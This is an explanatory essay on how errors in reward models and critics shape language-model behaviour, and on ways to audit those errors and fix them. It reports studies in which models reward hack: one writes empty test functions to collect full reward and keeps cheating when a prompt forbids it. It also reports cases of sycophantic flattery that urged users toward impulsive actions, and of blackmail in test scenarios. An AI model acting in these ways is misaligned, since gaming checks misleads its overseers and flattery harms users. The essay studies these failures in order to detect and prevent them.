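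The harm from a scoring error therefore depends partly on how the model interprets the behavior that earns the reward. Two runs with the same error and almost the same amount of cheating can produce policies that differ greatly in safety. However, Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization.

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute reproduced part of this result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They built the same kinds of flaws into programming problems and trained models that knew about the flaws from either documents or a prompt. The prompted models gave the most extreme examples of misalignment, but some of the models trained on documents were misaligned more often overall.

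One of the most misaligned models was an Olmo model with only 7 billion parameters. Learning to reward hack can evidently make small models more broadly misaligned, so size alone may not explain why vigji found no effect in Olmo 3. The results may also differ because these researchers deliberately made cheating easy and told the model how to do it, whereas vigji studied a model after its ordinary training.

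## Do the effects last after the reward model is gone?

A policy keeps what it learned from a discarded reward model as long as its weights stay the same. It is less certain that a trait survives further training or passes to a successor trained on the old model's replies.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a commercial product is fairly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

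The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

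The prompt could explain some of this, but not why mentions kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

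Comparing replies to the same task matters because replies to a request for a fantasy story might earn high scores and mention goblins for unrelated reasons. By the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues applied to language models, training will tend to spread a trait if replies with it score higher than replies to the same task without it. A lab can calculate the difference from logged scores or by rescoring saved replies, and OpenAI doesn't say which it did.

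The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the signal favored creature words, not the size of the bonus. Replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the signal was supposed to reward. To isolate the word's effect, OpenAI could have replaced only the word "goblin" in each reply and scored both versions, but that would require the signal itself, not just its old scores.

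OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could have come from a trained reward model, a general model with grading instructions, or something else. The case shows that a grader's bias can spread and last, but it may not involve a discarded network.

### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. As training made creature words more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same factor. For example, if the share of replies with a goblin rose from 1% to 5% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. The formula for the ideal policy does not predict this, because it treats every prompt separately. Training the real network seems to have made the words more likely by roughly the same factor across all prompts.

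The habit then appeared in GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's replies, and developers reused some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use such words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

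After OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 used creature words less. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used them more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which lists the creatures by name.

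It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused replies. Given when its training began, the model may also have been trained with the same reward signal, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that removed only the signal or only the creature words in the data.

### Why a rollback was enough for GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had fixed a more serious problem much faster. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

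According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

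A change in weighting alone can cause such a problem. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering reply's score by 0.3 points, while the user-feedback signal raises it by 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined score falls by 0.14 points. With weights of 60% and 40%, it rises by 0.02, so training now favors flattery.

OpenAI's standard test results looked good before the release, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

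The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a version of the policy not trained with the new mix of rewards, which it could restore without first identifying the responsible signal. The goblin habit was harder to remove because it went back several models and had entered the training data for the next one. Restoring an older model would not have cleaned that data. Rolling back a bad update likewise can't undo the influence of its replies if developers have already reused them.

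### Habits that spread to other prompts

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They taught two small open models four behaviors, including mentioning goblins and reward hacking, under 15 different prompts. For each of the resulting 120 models they measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

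Habits learned under a prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely. Habits usually stayed more confined when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its default. The average correlation between this distance, measured before training, and how confined the habit stayed was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Earlier training also affected how far a trait spread. In one test, the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under other prompts. The narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4, so it spread more than it would have without the goblin training. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a reward that affects only one personality in an early model could have wider effects in a later one.

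These models learned from demonstrations, but Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, running GRPO on programming problems. The flawed grader gave full reward if the model defined its own test function and that function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. The trained model cheated this way in 49.8% of its replies under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly prohibited cheating. A new instruction therefore may not suppress behavior learned from a flawed grader.

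An added penalty kept the model's replies close to the original model's when there was no system prompt, but left the model freer to change under the training prompt. With this penalty, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt, and accuracy under the training prompt still rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, almost as much as without the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy rose only to 40.7%.

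### Does further training remove a trait?

A direct test would be to train a policy against a reward model with a known error, correct the error, and measure the resulting trait as ordinary training continued. The available experiments only approximate this test.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) uses two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as its starting point. Other researchers had trained both to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, one using only example replies and the other starting with documents about the philosophy. This training made both versions less likely to harm people or copy themselves to another system in test scenarios.

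De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both on generic instructions unrelated to the philosophy, using answers that the models had written themselves. They measured how much of the original effect disappeared:

share lost = (misbehavior now − misbehavior just after the philosophy training) / (misbehavior of the original model − misbehavior just after the philosophy training)

For example, if the philosophy training had cut misbehavior from 50% to 10% and it later rose to 45%, the share of the reduction lost would be 88%. The version trained only on example replies did lose 88% at its worst point, while the version also trained on documents lost at most 39%. Meanwhile, scores on a test of scientific knowledge recovered, so a developer who tracked only capabilities would have seen an improvement.

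Harmless further training can evidently erase much of a trait without targeting it. But the researchers ran the experiment once per version, and the trait came from supervised training. A trait learned from reward might be easier or harder to erase.

Whether a model keeps training on its old data may matter as much as how much new training it gets. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), humans taught small simulated learners to respect a constraint, and the learners then moved to an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Networks that stopped training on their earlier experience went from violating the constraint less than 1% of the time to more than 99% within five exposures to each situation. Networks that kept replaying all their earlier experience largely retained what they had learned.

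Replay preserved bad habits as well. Some learners spent 2,000 generations in the environment that ignored the constraint before interacting with any humans. With full replay, they still violated the constraint about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with humans. These learners are far simpler than language models, but reusing a model's old replies for fine-tuning resembles replay and could preserve a habit after developers have fixed the reward.

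### Good behavior can last too

OpenAI has tested whether reinforcement learning can make desirable traits last. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had written criteria for a good reply. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

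The trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the researchers kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits. This control is close to the comparison that defines a lasting mark, because only the reward differed.

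As a side effect, the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But refusals don't explain most of the gains. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The traits also persisted when prompts pushed against them. A prompt that asked for misleading medical guidance reduced the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but reduced the trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the trained model had not simply stopped responding to instructions.

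To test persistence through further training, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
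| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model that had been through reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show that the beneficial rewards were responsible, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They also warn that training could lock in undesirable traits. If reinforcement learning entrenches behavior in general, a trait that came from a grader's error could also be hard to remove.

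In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether good traits taught before reinforcement learning survive it. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. They trained three on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and trained two of those three on higher-quality fine-tuning data as well. All four then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, and the advantage from the documents and better data persisted throughout. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

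### What a successor inherits

Reused replies could have a large effect on safety, at least in Google's models. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models performed very similarly to the released ones on a range of safety tests. A reward error could therefore affect a successor more through the replies it leaves in the fine-tuning data than through the successor's own reinforcement learning.

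Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced two unwanted traits through such data: doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, changing only which model wrote the replies. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not when the replies came from Olmo's original data, Kimi or GLM.

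Removing the suspicious examples hardly helped. When the researchers dropped the roughly 7% of prompts whose replies mentioned dates and kept Gemini's replies to the rest, the model was still confused about dates. The confusion disappeared when they kept those prompts but replaced Gemini's replies to them with the ones from Olmo's data. They found the same pattern for blackmail when they dropped the roughly 5% of prompts that involved role-play or replaced Gemini's replies to them. Without those examples, the model apparently drew on related behavior in Gemini's other replies.

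The study doesn't establish that either trait began with a reward error. But if such a trait did, fixing the reward and deleting the obvious examples might not keep it out of the next model. Creature words are easy to filter out, but flattery or overconfidence can affect thousands of replies that no filter would flag, so having a different model rewrite those replies may work better.

A successor could also inherit a trait from an older model's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's trait passed to a policy that learned only from the judge's ratings. To find out which part of the ratings carried it, the researchers had two judges score every reply and trained on

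reward = c + α · s

where c is the average of the two scores and s is half the difference between them. At α = 1 the reward is the first judge's own score, and at α = 0 only the part that the judges share remains. In both settings tested, removing s eliminated the transfer, although s accounted for only a few percent of the variation in reward. The effect was fragile, since changing one sentence in the description of the persona could also remove it. Where it does occur, filtering the older model's replies would not help, because the new model never trains on them.

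## What can an audit of a reward model or critic find, and what does it miss?

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal only after the habit had reached the next model. An auditor could look for such a bias before reinforcement learning starts, because a reward model can score any text, including text that no policy has written. A critic is harder to audit because its predictions are about one policy and change as that policy learns.

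### Paired tests

In a paired test, the reward model scores two replies that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. If the scores differ consistently over many pairs, the model favors or penalizes that feature. Whether that is an error depends on the feature, so the auditor also needs a rule for how an unbiased model would behave.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four strong recent ones and an older one called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they had a small Llama model solve grade-school math problems and picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each, both averaging under 200 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is short or long. DeBERTa did no better than chance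 when both solutions were short, but usually preferred the correct one when it was long. Several newer models were biased against length and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

To test for overconfidence, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. Ideally, a direct correct answer scores highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Every model instead scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

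The sycophancy test added an answer suggested by the user to each question, and used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. Not knowing the answer therefore can't explain why the model agreed with a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
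| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The margins of error are all below one percentage point. The AllenAI model would look excellent in a test that included only right suggestions.

Moving the correct answer within a list of options also changed the results by 2% to 28%. The researchers also tested whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 replies was under one language model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Real differences in quality may explain part of the correlation, because the test was not paired.

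### Correcting the scores

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. For length, they averaged the reward model's final internal state over long replies, did the same for short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. With p as that direction, scaled to a length of one, and h as the state for a new reply, the correction is

corrected state = h − α · (p · h) · p

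At α = 1, this removes everything along p. Suppose the state is (3, 2), p is (1, 0), and the score is 0.5 times the first number plus the second. The score falls from 3.5 to 2, and the first number no longer affects it. If the first number also carried information about whether the answer was correct, that information is lost too.

The correction worked fairly well for length, hedging and position. In DeBERTa, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers count this as no meaningful loss because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is generous, since the top five models on the test are about five points apart.

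The right correction strength varied between models. At α = 1, the correlation between the confidence a reward model favored and whether the answer was correct rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The correction did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage.

### Automated search

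Paired tests cover only the features that an auditor thinks of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose the features instead. Their search works as follows:

- Several open models reply to prompts on a given topic, and the reward model scores the replies.
- A language model suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring replies. The researchers don't mention biases in its instructions, so that it won't just list the well-known ones.
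- Another model rewrites replies to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
- The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them, and repeats.

Each feature gets two numbers:

R = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

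J = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature

A feature counts as a bias if R is above zero and J is below 0.5.

The researchers ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. On questions about politics, one sampled reply contained a typo, so the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points. It moved on to doubled words, which lowered the score by 0.76, then to extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91, and finally to triple spaces between words, which raised it by 0.41. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs. A human auditor would be unlikely to think of this test.

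A search through hundreds of features will flag some by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 features with no real effect would produce about five false alarms. The researchers therefore retested the surviving features on new prompts, with rewriting models from three companies, and multiplied each p-value by the number of features tested (the Bonferroni correction). After removing duplicates and harmless features by hand, they tested the remaining 17 on a third set of prompts. Ten were significant at the 1% level for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven did not meet that standard, even though they had passed every earlier check.

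One of the 17 candidates was a made-up quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested replies that added specific false details about a fictitious event. These details raised the score by 2.52 points (margin of error 0.51), but the judge preferred the replies containing them in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point gap predicts a 93% chance that people would prefer the fabricated version.

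To find out what the search misses, the researchers added artificial preferences to a reward model's scores. The search's first step was most likely to suggest the right feature when a moderate share of the sampled replies had it, so features that almost no reply or almost every reply has are easy to miss. The search also discards any flaw that the judge shares with the reward model. Results for one topic may not apply to others. For example, Skywork-V2-8B favored lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mix of prompts. The search found candidates in only 7 of 20 topics, and the researchers don't claim to have found every bias.

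### Opinion surveys and internal features

Some audits treat the reward model as a survey respondent. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models questions from American opinion polls and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages:

share for an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all answers

Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were mostly the same, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings of the groups. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Tests for stereotypes also found biases, but these varied by model, and adding instructions to the prompt did not reliably remove them.

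The overall match is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the scores. If one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. If another scores them 3 and 0, the shares are 95% and 5%. Where 70% of people chose the first answer, the second model looks much less representative, even though both models rank the answers the same way. Elle argues that reward models with the same rankings would train the same policy, but under a KL penalty the size of the scores also affects the policy.

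Christian and colleagues, who found that reward models inherit values from their base models, used a more exhaustive method, scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 versions of their questions. On average, five of the Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens were about relationships and none were about individual achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The difference between the families was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The questions about the worst thing served as a control, because a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would have ranked them highly there too.

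Other researchers look inside the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find internal features related to safety, then tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so auditors can trace each score to a few features. This could show why a score is high, which paired tests can't do directly. But Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had less success finding undesirable features this way than with rewritten replies.

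### What a critic audit would measure

The simplest measurement is explained variance. According to *EVPO* (2026), whether it is above or below zero reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts training. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), the explained variance of a 7-billion-parameter model's critic rose from 0.52 after warm-up to 0.79 at the end of training.

A critic can get a good score just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose the policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the critic always predicts 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Its explained variance is 0.64. If an auditor picks one correct and one incorrect attempt at random across both problems, the critic ranks them correctly 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But it can't tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same problem. *Unlocking the Critic* therefore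 also calculates ranking accuracy within each problem, which here would be 50%.

A more direct check, already used to test for value flattening, compares the critic's prediction partway through a reply with the average reward when the same policy completes that reply repeatedly. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), an ordinary critic's error grew as replies went on. At the last point tested, its mean squared error was about 0.15 and it ranked 78% of pairs correctly. A critic with extra information had an error of 0.05 and ranked 94% correctly.

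For safety, the most useful measurement would be how the critic responds when the auditor swaps a feature, for example by replacing a neutral sentence with a flattering one. A higher prediction wouldn't prove that the critic is wrong, because the grader may really reward flattery. The auditor has to subtract that part:

critic's error = change in its prediction − change in the average reward of the rollouts

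If flattery raises the critic's prediction by 0.15 and the average reward by 0.10, only 0.05 is the critic's own error, and the other 0.10 comes from the grader. Separating the two takes a lot of computation. With 128 rollouts, an estimated success rate near 50% is typically off by about 4 percentage points, so detecting an error of 0.05 requires many pairs. One hundred pairs would need 25,600 rollouts, whereas a paired test of a reward model on the same number of pairs needs 200 scores.

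Apparently nobody has published such a safety audit of a language model's critic. The tests described here measure performance. *VRPO* (2025) comes somewhat closer. It redesigned the value model to cope with noisy rewards, and answer length stayed stable, while policies trained with ordinary PPO and GRPO exploited the reward by producing much longer answers. In the CoinRun study, researchers did test a critic for safety reasons by showing it scenes with and without the coin. The critic's value estimates did not match the policy's behavior, so auditing a critic could mislead us about what the policy will do.

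### Can an audit confirm that a fix worked?

After finding a bias, a developer will want to remove it and check the result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that tests on a fixed set of replies can't settle whether the fix worked, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every reply in the set. Three very different outcomes can look identical:

- Successful mitigation: the trained policy's true quality improves, and no other unwanted feature changes.
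- Bias substitution: the policy shifts to another unwanted feature, and quality stays the same or falls.
- Overcorrection: no other unwanted feature changes, but quality falls.

A simplified version of their proof uses a reply's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Only accuracy matters, but the reward model adds up all three. The developer removes length from the score. The three features are unrelated in the audit set, so the corrected score no longer depends on length there, and its dependence on the other two is unchanged.

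In the policy's own replies, however, the features may be related. If they are normally distributed, removing length from the score changes the ideal policy's average for each other feature by

−(covariance of that feature with length in the starting policy's replies) / β

Removing the old reward for length also removes the increase it caused in whatever tended to accompany length. The table shows four possible starting policies with β = 1.

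| Correlations with length in the starting policy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy −0.5, confidence 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| Accuracy −0.5, confidence −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more confidence too |
| Accuracy +0.3, confidence −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| Accuracy +0.5, confidence 0 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

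The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in all four rows, so every result computed from the audit set is the same too. More replies or more features in the audit set wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on correlations in a different set of replies.

The theorem doesn't establish how often each outcome occurs, and it doesn't rule out finding a bias with paired tests. It also assumes that the audit replies don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, an auditor can weight each reply by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. That estimate is unreliable when training favors replies that the starting policy rarely produces.

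Tests of ranking accuracy also miss the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the earlier example, where training raised a feature from 1% of replies to 60%, training on halved scores would have raised it to only 11%. Corrections often change the scale as a side effect, so a policy may change for that reason alone.

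### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also produced the problem in real training. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measurement | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
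| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen no problem. But the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty barely changed trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52% and the results for the smaller penalty were mostly not significant.

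Lamparth and colleagues classify this as bias substitution, with confidence replacing length. That is plausible because hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to penalize it. But they did not directly test whether the policy relied more on confidence to earn reward. The 4-point rise in confidence is also small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had audited the same reward model, but the biases they found did not include stated confidence.

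Published corrections can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation grew from 0.10 to 0.12. These results can differ because some questions call for longer answers and also tend to get higher scores. Only comparisons within a prompt matter for training. When the researchers used the AllenAI model to pick the best of many answers to math problems, the correction reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

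The probe from *One Bias After Another* did better. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models, and best-of-n selection improved with four of them, but the selected replies got worse with the AllenAI model.

### Testing on the policy's own replies

The remedy is to use the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then examine the resulting replies. Lamparth and colleagues proved that measuring the change in true quality and the change in every other unwanted feature is enough to tell the outcomes apart. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, reporting the scale of the scores, and repeating the test with two starting policies from different model families.

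They reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias, and none reported all the evidence needed to confirm success. Twelve showed that the policy's quality improved but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) is a more recent example of evidence from fixed tests. It used 50 scored pairs of replies to identify six possible biases, such as a preference for polished or prestigious language, and then used those biases to retrain reward models. Three reward models then did better on two tests of bias. By the theorem, those results alone can't establish that a policy trained on the new scores would be less biased.

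The remedy can rule out only the side effects that someone measures. It relies on averages, so it could miss a change that severely affects a few replies. It also requires a measure of true quality, so for open-ended tasks developers still need human comparisons or an independent judge.

### Compared with auditing only the policy

Even if the policy's own replies are the real test, auditing the reward model can show where a trait came from. Auditing only the policy would catch problems from any source, including critics, auxiliary heads and training data, but it may not identify the source. In the hidden-objective audit game, the team that had only the model's replies could not tell whether the model's odd habits had one cause or many.

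Testing for rare behavior also takes much less work with a reward model than with a policy. If a policy does something harmful in one reply out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a reward model, the auditor can write the harmful reply and compare its score with that of a harmless version.

Auditors can also run the test before training. For example, paired tests of the user-feedback signal behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update might have shown, before any policy learned from it, that the signal favored flattery.

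However, a reward model's scores can't show what the policy learned. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy may never pick up some of the biases they found, because it would rarely write such replies. Triple spacing is a likely example. In the tampering experiment, by contrast, reward models that passed the paired test for the word "AI" still made the policy use it more often. A reward-seeking policy may even adopt behavior that its reward model never rewarded.

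A reward model's overall accuracy is also only a moderately good guide to how well its policy turns out. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between accuracy on a standard benchmark and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

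## Should labs keep these networks?

An auditor can test a reward model only while the lab still has it. If the lab deletes the network, training another on the same preferences won't reproduce the same errors. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, and their scores still differed because each model used a different random seed. To reproduce the original, the lab would need its seed, data, code and settings, which it may not have kept.

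### What labs keep and publish

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most developers deployed only the policy from a PPO run and either never saved the critic or never released it. Closed labs generally don't explain what happens to their old reward models. OpenAI did discuss the reward signals behind ChatGPT's references to goblins and GPT-4o's flattery, but only after the behavior had reached users.

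The most relevant public promise is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, in which the company promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for "significant internal use", for at least as long as it exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than any other lab had visibly done.

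Anthropic's promise doesn't mention reward models or critics, though it does cover a released Claude model that also grades replies. A specialized reward model might score millions of replies inside the company, which is significant use in one sense, but "deployed" more naturally describes models that employees work with. Most of Anthropic's reasons for the promise also apply better to assistants than to graders: some users are attached to old models, some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have morally relevant preferences. The remaining reason, that researchers can still learn a lot from past models, applies just as well to reward models.

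Skywork, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have published reward models, which allowed Fein and colleagues to test Skywork's and Ai2's for length bias and sycophancy. But outsiders can learn little from an open reward model about the private one that trained a commercial chatbot. To trace an error from a reward model to the policy it trained, researchers need both networks from the same training run, and preferably the data and some intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 comes closer than most developers to providing all of these, because it also publishes training data and models from several stages of training.

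### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California and New York appear to require developers to keep a reward model or a critic. These laws mostly require written descriptions.

Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, developers of general-purpose models must document, among other things, their training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer that used a reward model should probably mention it under the last item. The annex doesn't require developers to include the network itself, and it sets no retention period.

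Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its documentation form recommends about 400 words on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main choices. The form's sample answer describes training on human preferences without mentioning a reward model, so a developer could follow the sample and leave it out too. Regulators can request this part of the form, but companies that build products on the model don't receive it. Developers have to keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's AI Office can also request further information it needs for its work, but it can't obtain a network the developer has deleted.

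The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the European Commission describes as small. These providers must keep descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for ten years after release. Their duties after a serious incident are more relevant to graders. Under the Commission's text, serious incidents include deaths, major cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, so flattery that worsened a user's mental illness might qualify. Within 60 days after the incident is resolved, the developer must submit a final report that analyzes the root cause, including the factors that contributed to the model's outputs.

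A reward model's error could be one of those factors. But the developer only has to report to the best of its knowledge, and it must keep information gathered about the incident for five years, but not records of the earlier training run. A developer that had deleted its graders could therefore comply by reporting that it couldn't determine why the model behaved as it did.

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports. If they redact anything from these documents, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't cover training records. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A network that outputs only a score probably doesn't qualify, even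 if the developer built it from a model that does.

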